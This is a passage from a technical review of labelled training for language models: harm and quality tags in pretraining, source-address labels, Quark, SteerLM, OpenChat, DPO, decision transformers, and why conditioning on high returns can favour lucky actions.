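*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., August 2026) tested timing more cleanly, though with short first-person moral reflections instead of grades. It inserted them into about 10% of the pretraining documents, either throughout pretraining or only near the end, and the same tokens counted towards the loss in both cases. Models trained on the reflections throughout chose the less risky option in moral dilemmas more often, by about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion. On jailbreaks, which are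 prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, late insertion did as well or better. So timing matters for some behaviour even when the amount of data is fixed, and starting early isn't always better.

### Harmfulness tags

*Safety Pretraining* trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a tag on harmful text. A classifier built from 10,000 GPT-4-graded examples scored the data for harm from 0 to 5. The tag took up 5% of the positions in passages the classifier flagged, which worked better than 3% or 10%.

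Safe text has no label, so there is no GOOD label to condition on, and the researchers instead steered generation away from the tag for unsafe text. Their program keeps several candidate continuations of a reply and, at each step, uses the model to compute the probability that the tag comes next. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probability of the tag and keeps the most likely of the rest. This stage uses no outside scorer.

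They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, after further training on school mathematics problems. Such training contains nothing harmful but tends to weaken a model's refusals. An ordinary model complied with 38.8% of the requests and the complete system with 8.4%, with no loss on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The tags account for only part of this difference, because the researchers had also added harmful web pages rewritten as educational text, refusals, and moral lessons to the pretraining data, and these additions alone reduced the rate to 20.0%.

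They also compared early with late tags. The rate was about 8% with tags in pretraining and about 30% with tags only in fine-tuning. The model with late tags had standard pretraining, so it probably also lacked the rewritten pages and moral lessons. If so, the 22-point gap reflects all of these differences, and the experiment doesn't show how much early tagging contributes by itself.

### Source addresses as labels

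Labels can also make training more efficient, which was not Korbak and colleagues' aim. Gao and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, using website addresses as labels for the first 90% of training. They used plain documents for the last 10% so that the models would also work without an address.

After 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses averaged 56.7 across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model scored 55.7 on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses saved a third of the data. Labels helped at all four model sizes, and the billion-parameter models seemed to gain more than the smallest. The margins are small, and the researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once, but they give reasons to think that repeated runs would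 differ little.

The final stretch of plain text was necessary. A model trained only on documents with addresses did worse than an ordinary model when given no address, and its score on a set of hard science questions fell by 13.9 points.

Replacing each web address with a meaningless code worked too. Gao and colleagues concluded that addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. The model can learn what the documents in each group have in common from the documents themselves. If quality labels work the same way, the words "good" and "bad" contribute nothing, and the model has to learn the scorer's standard from the passages that share a label.

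### Quality labels on a 7.5-billion-parameter model

The largest test of quality labels from the first step of pretraining is *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, NVIDIA, May 2026), which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter transformer from scratch on roughly 100 billion tokens. A 30-billion-parameter model graded documents from 1 to 5 based on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual accuracy and efficiency. The label was one of five ordinary words or phrases, from "low" to "high", and it counted towards the loss. The researchers labelled only the mathematics and code documents, about 15% of the data.

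| Test | Plain training | With quality labels |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.8 | 37.7 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.4 | 42.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | 19.6 | 24.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 58.1 | 56.1 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 65.6 | 65.8 |
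| Average | 43.1 | 48.7 |

The baseline could also use any of the five label words as a prompt, so the gain comes from training with the labels, not from the prompt word. It is much larger than the gain from addresses. Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that three coarse quality bands made no noticeable difference. The NVIDIA researchers used five bands, but the more important difference may be that they labelled only the subjects in which good and bad documents differ clearly. When they labelled a whole general corpus for a model that had already trained on 95 billion tokens, the average was almost the same as with the 15%, at 53.2 against 53.1. The mix of gains was different, and they suspect that the scores on ordinary web pages were too noisy to help.

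Labels also saved computation. In runs that continued from the 95-billion-token model, plain training needed up to 2.8 times as much computation to reach the same score, even after including the computation used for grading. When given no label, the models trained with labels did about as well as plain ones, so they needed a label to show the benefit.

Cui and colleagues report that performance on code did not rise steadily with the quality label. They suspect that their grader, which had instructions for judging prose, gave high marks to tidy, conventional code. If so, the labels reflected the grader's standard, as they did with the Python style checker, and not how well the code worked.

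Their headline claim of training on up to 18 trillion tokens refers to a separate model with 12 billion parameters, which had seen 12 or 18 trillion tokens of ordinary data before any label appeared. The researchers then continued training for up to 34 billion tokens on labelled mathematics or code, which is about 0.2% of 18 trillion. Training with labels usually beat plain training over that stretch. At 18 trillion tokens, however, the mathematics runs made the model worse than before, and labels only reduced the decline. With labels, its GSM8K score fell from 92.1 to 87.5. These runs are evidence about late specialisation. As far as these experiments go, there is still no public test of quality labels from the first step at trillions of tokens.

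### Is it better to label or to filter?

In the 2023 experiment, conditional training beat filtering on both measures of toxicity but did worse on code style and HumanEval. The later work suggests that the better method depends on what the developer wants to remove.

Removing harmful examples from the training data can make a model's behaviour worse. In *Safety Pretraining*, attack success rose from 38.8% to 43.8% when the model was trained only on text with a harm score of 0. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text has no basis for learning how to respond to it. Minder and colleagues' models with moral reflections did better than both their plain model and their filtered model, which skipped the loss on harmful documents.

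Filtering for quality, as opposed to safety, seems to lose its appeal as training runs grow. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked documents by how closely they resembled the benchmarks they cared about, and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. The strictest filter won at small budgets, and lighter ones overtook it as the budget rose. The best share to keep, as a percentage of tokens, followed the formula

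F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Multiplying the budget by 16 doubles the share worth keeping. At 10²² operations the formula gives about 13%, and at about 4 × 10²⁵ it reaches 100%, though that is an extrapolation. If it held, a large developer would gain nothing by deleting text with low scores of this kind, and a label would be the only way left to use them. The shift was much slower when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and only trained it for longer.

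Gao and colleagues compared labeling documents with their addresses to selecting the best 70% of a larger pool. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 with addresses, 56.0 with selection, and 55.7 with neither. Because the data had already passed through the same selection program once, they present this as evidence that selection has diminishing returns and that developers can combine it with labels, not that labels are better in general.

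Putting GOOD in front of the prompt does not remove dangerous knowledge, such as weapon-making instructions from the BAD passages, from the model's parameters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how well filtering the training data removes knowledge. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

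Two methods filter medical text token by token. In one, the model reads the medical tokens as context, but the training loss excludes them. In the other, a placeholder also replaces the medical tokens, so the model never reads them. Both methods preserved more of the model's biology ability than deleting whole documents did, for the same reduction in medical ability.

The effect of filtering grew with scale. An ordinary model needed only one 7,000th of the computation to match the medical ability of a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token replacement, and about one 30th to match one trained with documents deleted. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. This is consistent with the finding that quality filters should become lighter as training budgets grow, because quality filters aim to make the model better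 at everything, while these filters aim to make it worse at one thing.

Filtering also did not make these models harder to train to refuse. After refusal training on medical questions, the token-filtered models did better than the unfiltered baseline, whereas the safe-only model in *Safety Pretraining* would lead one to expect the opposite. Rathi and Radford call this surprising and contrast it with earlier work on toxicity. A possible reason for the difference is that a model can recognise medicine as a subject and decline to discuss it, while toxicity is a manner of writing that can appear in a reply on any subject.

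### Use in deployed models

Filtering is the more visible practice in industry. Rathi and Radford, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta, write that most frontier labs use basic data filtering as part of their safety work.

Public evidence of labelling is limited. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2023 that Google had got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a language model released that year. According to *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open training corpus that also reviews what developers disclose, Google scored toxicity with Perspective API but did not state the length of the passages it scored or the threshold, and described the control tokens too briefly for anyone to reproduce the method. Huang and colleagues' report on Step 3.5 Flash gives more detail, and describes labels on its pretraining text over trillions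 of tokens. Other developers may also label their data, but few publish their pretraining recipes in enough detail to tell.

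## How are reward labels used to fine-tune a trained model?

Few groups can afford to label a corpus and train a model on it from scratch. Most start with a model already trained on plain text and want to change something specific about it. Reward labels work here too, and nobody has to collect graded text first, because the model can generate text for a scorer to grade. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), short for "quantized reward konditioning", uses a loop in which the model writes text, a scorer grades it, and the model trains on it with labels based on the grades.

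### The Quark loop

Quark needs a trained model, a set of prompts and a scorer. Each round has four steps.

1. Sample. The model writes a continuation of every prompt. In the first round it has no labels yet, so this is simply the original model's writing. In later rounds, the program puts the top label in front of each prompt.
2. Score. The scorer grades each continuation, which then joins a pool containing everything from earlier rounds.
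3. Sort. The program ranks the whole pool by score and cuts it into K equal groups, the reward quantiles. Each quantile has its own label, from r₁ for the lowest scores to r_K for the highest.
4. Train. The model trains on samples from every quantile, each behind its own label, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

After training, the label is always r_K. The toxicity experiment used K = 5, 85,000 training prompts, and 16 rounds of sampling over 8,000 training steps.

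Training maximises the average of this quantity, drawing from all K quantiles equally often:

log p(y | x, r_k) − β · Σₜ D( p₀(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p(· | x, r_k, y₍<ₜ₎) )

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of y before token t, p₀ is the original model, and p is the new one. The first term is ordinary next-token training with a label in front. The second is a KL penalty that compares the two models' predictions across the whole vocabulary at every position.

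The penalty measures divergence from the original model to the new one, the reverse of the usual RLHF penalty, so it mostly protects variety. It made only a small difference in these experiments. The model's toxicity score on validation prompts was 0.194 with the penalty (β = 0.05) and 0.192 without it. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to another language model, was 12.72 with the penalty and 13.29 without it. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text.

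### A pool of ten samples

Suppose the model writes ten replies to people whose bread did not rise, and a civility scorer grades each reply from 0 to 1. With K = 5 labels, the program sorts the replies by score and assigns two to each label, with label 5 for the highest scores. The model trains on the labeled replies, then writes ten more under label 5, and the program sorts all twenty into the five labels again.

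| Label | Scores after round 1 | Scores after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.74 | 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.42 | 0.81, 0.74, 0.70, 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.20, 0.05 | 0.42, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 |

In this invented example, the first ten replies average 0.66 and the second ten average 0.85. The reply that scored 0.96 drops from label 5 to label 4, although its text is the same. A quantile label depends on a reply's rank within the current pool, so as the model's writing improves, a reply needs a higher score to get the top label.

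In labelled pretraining, the threshold is fixed and nothing pushes the model towards higher scores. Every update in Quark is also next-token prediction, but the loop as a whole pushes scores up, and Lu and colleagues classify Quark as a reinforcement learning algorithm.

Quark also ranks the whole pool together instead of ranking each prompt's replies separately. A prompt that tends to provoke insults therefore contributes mostly samples with low labels, so the model starts with few good examples for the prompts where it needs them. Sampling under the top label in later rounds should help add more.

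### Results on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF at the time. PPO doesn't use reward labels and instead trains with a value function, usually a second network, that predicts the reward. It makes tokens more probable when the reward exceeds that prediction and less probable when it falls short, and it limits the size of each update. A second network can double the number of parameters to train, and PPO has more settings to tune than Quark.

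The toxicity experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 large, with Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, as the scorer. Each model then generated 25 sampled continuations for each of 10,000 harmless-looking prompts. The main measure, average maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity | Variety (distinct word pairs) |
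|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, unchanged | 0.527 | 52.0% | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| Further training on non-toxic text only | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.21 | 0.84 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 14.27 | 0.80 |
| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 12.47 | 0.80 |

Quark reduced toxicity slightly more than PPO did, and its text stayed closer to ordinary GPT-2 writing. Both results also held on prompts for short stories, which neither model was trained on. Toxicity on those prompts was 0.193 for Quark and 0.234 for PPO.

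The margin over PPO is too small to be strong evidence of an improvement. Lu and colleagues ran the PPO baseline themselves and did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. Perspective API provided both the training reward and the test score.

Human raters are a better check than the automatic scores, and they saw less difference. Comparing pairs of continuations of 100 prompts from the same source as the training prompts, they judged Quark's text less toxic than the original model's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against both PPO and the model trained further on non-toxic text, the split was 12% each way, despite the large gap in the automatic scores. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline, but these two results are ties. Quark did lead on the story prompts, by 15% to 8% against PPO. Raters also judged Quark's text more fluent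 more often, by 28% to 18% against PPO on the first set of prompts.

The sentiment experiment used a classifier that separates positive from negative writing. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, Quark produced positive continuations 46.6% of the time, PPO 43.1%, and CTRL, which learned its control codes in pretraining, 18.9%. When the goal was negative text, on prompts that GPT-2 continued positively 99% of the time, Quark lowered that share to 27.5% and PPO to 32.2%. Raters agreed with the classifier, judging Quark's text more positive than PPO's by 16% to 6% when the goal was positive text, and more negative by 37% to 21% when the goal was negative text.

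Quark did less well against repetition, the tendency of small models to loop over the same phrase. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of repeated tokens, received an overall human rating of 3.00 out of 5, compared with 2.77 for Quark and 3.87 for the two combined. When a developer can specify exactly which tokens are bad, a loss on those tokens targets them more directly than a reward label for the whole text.

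### How much the labels contribute

In a further toxicity test, training only on the top quantile lowered average maximum toxicity further, from 0.194 to 0.115, but it also raised perplexity from 12.72 to 21.92 and reduced variety from 0.79 to 0.43. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the few samples in that quantile. Training on the worse samples as well, under their own labels, seems to keep the writing varied. Korbak and colleagues later made the same argument for labelling over filtering in pretraining.

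Sampling with the top label matters just as much. Toxicity was 0.286 when labels were picked at random for sampling, and 0.291 when the original model generated all the samples. Using more quantiles also lowered toxicity, because the top group became more select, but it slightly reduced fluency.

The methods above deal with single replies. Lu and colleagues call their setting one-step, in contrast to the Decision Transformer, a 2021 method for games and robot control that conditions each decision on the reward still to come. An AI agent that searches a railway site, reads the timetable and books a ticket makes several decisions in sequence, and misreading one line early on may lead to a bad booking. A single label in front of the whole attempt does not distinguish that mistake from the sensible steps.

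### Other things a label can record

The variants that followed kept the basic recipe and changed what the label records.

In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) graded replies on several attributes separately. They started with a public set of chat replies that volunteers had rated, and kept seven of the rated attributes, including quality, helpfulness, toxicity and humour, on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained a scorer to predict these ratings, used it to grade more data, and put the grades in front of each reply as plain text, such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9". Users of the trained model set these values themselves. With humour set to 9, the model was asked for a good way to spend a day and answered, "By spending it with you, of course!"

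Their model had 43 billion parameters. GPT-4 graded its answers to 80 test questions, and the researchers reported the total as a percentage of the score of ChatGPT 3.5, then a leading chatbot. Fine-tuning on the chat data without labels gave 79.7%. Adding the human ratings as labels gave 96.2%, the largest single gain in the paper. Using the scorer's predictions as labels instead, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters, raised the score to 102.7%. More data and one round of training on the model's own graded replies raised it to 104.2%.

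GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, and SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's. Twelve human annotators also preferred SteerLM, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The RLHF models in the comparison used different base models and data, so the results show that labels help but provide little evidence on whether they beat RLHF. NVIDIA researchers later applied the method to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in *HelpSteer* (2023).

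Labels take much less work to produce when no person or classifier has to grade the answers. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2023) used about 70,000 conversations that people had shared online, roughly 6,000 of them with GPT-4 and the rest with the weaker GPT-3.5. Its method, C-RLFT, labels each conversation with the model that wrote the answers, and the fine-tuned model always generates under the GPT-4 label. C-RLFT also gives GPT-3.5 conversations a tenth of the weight of GPT-4 conversations in training.

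They tested a 13-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions, where an AI judge compared its answers with those of an OpenAI model.

| Training | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Labels and weights | 77.3% |
| Labels without weights | 74.0% |
| Weights without labels | 60.5% |
| No labels or weights, GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| No labels or weights, all conversations | 52.7% |

Wang and colleagues derive this method from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the penalty is measured against a model that already knows the labels. The best model is then

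π\*(y | x, c) ∝ π_c(y | x, c) · exp( r_c / β )

where c is the label and π_c is the distribution of answers that carry it. But the reward r_c depends only on the label, so once the label is given, the exponential is the same for every answer and disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The optimum is just π_c, the distribution that plain conditional training would learn. The weights can help only because the network shares parameters between the labels and has limited capacity, which fits their small effect in the table. The reward language adds little here, and the label does most of the work.

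*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the raw scores of several reward models in the prompt, rounded to one decimal place, so that one model can serve people with different priorities, such as helpfulness or caution. With RLHF, a developer would need a separate training run for each mix of priorities.

After a first stage of fine-tuning on labelled data, one method prompts the model for replies with near-maximum scores, grades them, discards those that are mediocre on every reward, and trains the model on the rest. At generation time, a formula converts a user's priorities into target scores. With two rewards, any reward with at least half of the weight gets its maximum score as the target, and the other gets a proportionally lower one. If both rewards run from −3 to 2 and a user puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness and 20% on harmlessness, the targets are 2.0 for helpfulness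 and −1.0 for harmlessness. In tests on chat and summarisation, this method gave better trade-offs than RLHF with weighted rewards and used about 10% as much GPU time.

A label can also be a sentence. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) describes turning human comparisons into training text that presents a worse answer and a better one in sequence, with words between them to indicate which is which. At generation time, the prompt asks for the good answer. The paper reports that human evaluators clearly preferred the method's summaries and dialogue to those of earlier methods. Unlike a grade alone, the comparison lets the model see how the better answer differs from the worse one.

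### Labels, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning

The researchers who chose labels mostly gave practical reasons. Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid PPO's extra networks and sensitive hyperparameters. Dong and colleagues said that generating text during training is slow, and objected that RLHF reduces human preferences to one number that users cannot adjust. Wang and colleagues had no preference comparisons, which they found expensive to collect. Yang and colleagues called RLHF costly and unstable.

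Direct preference optimisation (DPO), also published in 2023, met several of these complaints without labels. It needs pairs of answers in which people preferred a to b, and it minimises

−log σ( β · [ log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), π is the new model and π₀ the original. With β = 1, the loss starts at 0.69 for every pair. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, it falls to 0.22. DPO needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It also pushes poor answers down, whereas labelled fine-tuning teaches the model to produce them after a different label. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's software for this kind of training, presents SteerLM and DPO alike as ways to avoid complex reinforcement learning. That leaves labels with two advantages over DPO: they work without paired answers, and users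 can change them after training.

Practitioners have described a weakness in labelled fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict existing replies but never checks whether its own replies match the label. The 24.12 edition of NVIDIA's user guide similarly contrasts RLHF, which uses feedback on the model's own responses, with SteerLM, which learns from responses sorted into labelled categories.

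*HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies this as a shortcoming of the original SteerLM and adds a second stage to fix it. The model generates several replies for a requested set of scores, and a KL loss moves it towards the replies that a reward model scores as fitting the request. This brings the method closer to Quark and to reinforcement learning. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), which uses written comments as labels, reports that its own version of SteerLM drifted far from the starting model and reached a very large perplexity, while the model trained on comments stayed about as fluent as one trained with DPO. The comparison may be unfair to SteerLM, because it relies on a competitor's reimplementation with a different training procedure from the original.

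Two recent methods add token-level rewards to existing fine-tuning algorithms. *TGDPO* (2025) modifies DPO so that each token's reward affects how far it can move from the original model, and reports win rates up to 7.5 points higher than DPO's on a standard chat test. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (October 2026) modifies GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. Adding a reward for individual tokens improved average results by 2.5% to 9.4% across models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. It also improved two models that had already finished ordinary reinforcement learning.

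Both papers work on finding which parts of an answer earned the reward. A label in front of the answer doesn't directly help with this, because every token gets the same label. Quantiles also suit graded qualities such as civility better than the right-or-wrong rewards common in mathematics. If 30% of the answers in a pool are correct and K is 5, the top quantile contains only correct answers and the next is half correct and half wrong, and which answers land in each depends on how the program breaks ties. Two labels would be enough for such rewards, but Quark raises its standard from round to round by ranking answers, and correct answers would all rank the same.

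These are reasons to expect labels to be a poor fit for current reasoning models, but they are not measurements. The comparisons with RLHF and DPO described above date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now small or old, so they do not settle how labelled fine-tuning would compare with GRPO today. The new 2026 results for quality labels, such as those of Cui and colleagues, come from pretraining and continued pretraining, where there is a huge amount of existing text to grade and the model does not need to write its own.

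Reward labels have also been used in direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies them to image generators. People may prefer one picture overall even though another follows the prompt more closely, and ordinary DPO then trains the model away from the second picture, including its closer match to the prompt. The paper's method labels each pair with a win, a loss or a tie on every quality, and trains the model with the DPO loss given that label. It outperformed the methods it was compared with while using 18% of the training data for one image model and 3% for another.

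Jang and colleagues did not simply fine-tune on scores in the prompt, the approach Yang and colleagues took, because they thought it sidesteps the conflict within DPO and learns from a more limited signal. They kept the label because it lets users choose which quality to strengthen when they generate an image, and use guidance to amplify that choice.

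## What happens when the label asks for more than the training data contained?

Quark gives its top label to the best group of samples in the current pool, so the label always refers to samples that exist. Other methods use the score itself as the label, so a user can ask for a higher score than any in the data. Researchers developed these methods for games and simulated robots, where scores are easy to measure, and have tested such requests. They found that asking for the highest score in the data can work worse than asking for a lower one, because some high scores come from luck.

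### Predicting actions from a desired score

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and the sum of its rewards over an attempt is called the return. Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn to predict rewards or to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) instead makes the desired reward an input and the action the output. Training treats each stretch of the agent's past behavior as the correct response to a command describing it. If the agent earned 3 points between steps 40 and 60, its action at step 40 becomes an example of how to "get 3 points in 20 steps". A record of 1,000 steps gives about half a million such examples. When the agent acts, the command can specify twice the highest return it has ever earned.

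Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) developed the same idea at about the same time in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They observed that an attempt with a mediocre score is a perfect demonstration of how to get that score. Their method picks a target score, lets the agent act, labels the attempt with its actual score, trains on all stored attempts, and moves the targets towards the best scores so far. Quark later used a similar loop for text.

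In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on fixed records of past attempts, without collecting new ones. The label before each step is the return-to-go, the sum of the rewards still to come. If the target is 10 and the first move earns 3, the program lowers the target to 7 before the next move.

In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a decision transformer trained on 10,000 random attempts succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated only the successful attempts did about as well (95.1%). On four Atari games with little data, a decision transformer trained on all the data did much better than a network that imitated only the top 10%. In Pong they scored 106 and 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's level. On simulated robots with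 plentiful data, the two methods were about equal. This fits the earlier argument that labelling beats filtering mainly when data are scarce.

### Targets above the best recorded score

Within the range of the data, the decision transformer's actual returns followed the targets closely, almost perfectly in Pong and two of the robot tasks. In the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues also got returns above the best in the data by asking for them. They describe the model as "sometimes capable of extrapolation". But the Seaquest model scored only 2.5 on a scale where a professional gets 100, so the data left a lot of room for improvement.

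Other tests had worse results. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the target up to about the best return in the data and then drops sharply. The size of the drop depends on the quality of the data and the design of the network. The method used by Kumar and colleagues needs some new attempts to beat earlier ones, which they say relies on "generalization and random chance" and sometimes fails.

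If no recorded attempt had a return of 12, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the probability of any action given that return. The network still produces an action, but the data alone don't determine which one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a target "an extrapolation request".

A target outside a benchmark's usual range can also still be within the model's training data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes a simulated running robot that reached speeds above 10 on a task whose usual targets stop at 3. Its training data included runs by an expert, and the paper attributes the higher speeds to the variety in those data, so the result is not evidence that the model exceeded its data.

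Most labels for text have no value above the highest one used in training. For example, a model trained with GOOD and BAD has no label for "better than GOOD". But some labels are numbers written as ordinary text, such as SteerLM's grades from 0 to 9, so a user can type "quality:12". A request can also go beyond the training data by using a familiar label in an unfamiliar context. Lists of email addresses caused Korbak and colleagues' model to fail in this way, because GOOD almost never followed such a list in the data.

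### Asking for a lucky result

Suppose a gambler can choose between two machines. Machine A pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while machine B always pays 5. The training data contain 500 plays of each machine, and A paid 10 in 50 of its plays.

Every play that paid 10 was on machine A. A model trained on these plays and given the label 10 therefore always chooses A, and earns 1 on average. Given the label 5, it chooses B and earns 5. Given the label 0, it chooses A again, so the highest and lowest labels produce the same behaviour.

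The model has learned the probability of each action given the payment, but to choose well, the gambler needs the expected payment given each action. A payment of 10 proves that someone played A, but that doesn't make A a good way to earn money. More data of the same kind would not change the result, because the model has already learned the correct probabilities.

Conditioning on 10 raises the chance of a payment of 10 from 5%, when the gambler picks a machine at random, to 10%, when they always play A. But the average payment falls from 3 to 1, because the label specifies a payment of 10 rather than a high average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes this as a high target favouring actions with a high upper tail over those with a high expectation.

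Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a similar game. One action always paid 1. The other two were gambles that lost money on average, though one of them paid 1 half the time. Of the recorded plays that paid 1, a third came from that gamble, so a model conditioned on 1 chose it a third of the time and lost 0.17 per play on average. Even with the best target, the decision transformer only about broke even, at −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer did not improve when the data increased from 250,000 to 5 million steps.

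### When conditioning on a return works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved a limit on how far the average return can fall short of the target, given unlimited data and a network that learns it perfectly:

target − average return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. The world is nearly predictable, and ε is the largest chance that it departs from its usual response to an action. The share of recorded attempts whose return equals the target is at least α. The proof also requires the program to lower the target by each reward received, as the decision transformer does.

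If the world is fully predictable, ε is 0 and the model reaches any target that occurs in the data. If the target never occurs, α is 0 and the limit on the shortfall is infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. In the gambling example, with payments divided by 10, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05 for the highest target. The actual shortfall is 0.9, but the limit is 0.1 × 22 = 2.2, which is useless because the shortfall can never exceed 1.

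Conditioning can mislead even when outcomes don't depend on luck. In another of their examples, the first move leads to a good path that pays 1 per step or a bad path that pays 0.5. Whoever generated the data stayed on the good path with a probability of only 0.1 per step, and on the bad path with a probability of 0.5. A return of 3 takes three steps on the good path, with a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, or six on the bad one, with a probability of 0.5⁶ = 0.016. A model conditioned on 3 chooses the bad path about 16 times as often, although the good path earns the same return in half the time. If an attempt lasts at most H steps, only returns above H/2 lead the model to the good path. With 20 steps, fewer than one recorded attempt in 10 billion would have such a return.

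These conditions concern actions, but they also help explain why labels worked well on text. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that each choice in text generation has a deterministic effect, since choosing a token adds it to the text. If a scorer always gives the same text the same grade, a model that has learned the label perfectly will always write text that earns GOOD when given the GOOD label.

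Luck becomes a problem again when the label depends on something outside the text. Suppose a developer labels stock tips GOOD if the share price later doubled. Tips on volatile shares will be overrepresented among the GOOD ones, so a model conditioned on GOOD will recommend volatile shares more often. The same problem arises with AI agents that browse websites, and with chatbots whose users can reply in many ways, if developers label whole interactions by how they ended.

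### Repairs

Paster and colleagues label each attempt with the average return of similar attempts instead of its own return. They prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that an attempt reached the goal gives no extra information about how the world responded to the actions. A payment of 10 fails this condition because it reveals that machine A paid out.

Their method, ESPER, has three stages:

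1. A network sorts the attempts into clusters. Training penalises any clustering that helps a second network predict the chance events, so the clusters must reflect what the agent did.
2. Another network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. The agent learns to predict actions from that average, in place of the return each attempt actually got.

In the gambling example, the plays on A would all get the label 1 and the plays on B the label 5, so the highest label now selects B. ESPER reached the maximum of 1.0 in Paster and colleagues' own gambling game and won up to about 80% of its games of 2048, against about 60% for the decision transformer. But ESPER needs a good model of how the world responds, and its clustering is sensitive to its settings.

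In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address another limit of standard return conditioning, which is that it cannot beat the best attempt in the data. Suppose one recorded game earned 9 points in its first half and 3 in its second, another earned 2 and then 9, and both were in the same position at half-time. A model conditioned on 12 copies the first game. At half-time it has earned 9 points, so its target falls to 3 and it copies the weak second half. Their method instead sets the target at each step to the highest return recorded from the current position. At half-time this is 9, so the model switches to the other game's second half and earns 18 in total.

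This combines pieces of recorded attempts into a whole that no single attempt contains, using only steps that appear in the data. It doesn't solve the problem of luck, because the highest recorded payment in the gambling example is still 10.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, though it may barely change behaviour. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, chosen equally often, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. The guarantee applies only to the event that earns the label, such as scoring above a threshold, so a developer who wants a high average score needs labels that reflect the average. One way is to label each play GOOD with probability proportional to its score. If the maximum score is 10, a play that scored 10 always gets GOOD, and one that scored 5 gets it half the time.

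| Rule for GOOD | GOOD plays out of 1,000 | Share of A after GOOD | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | – | 50% | 3.0 |
| Chance proportional to payment | 300 | 17% | 4.3 |
| Payment of at least 5 | 550 | 9% | 4.6 |
| Payment of 10 | 50 | 100% | 1.0 |
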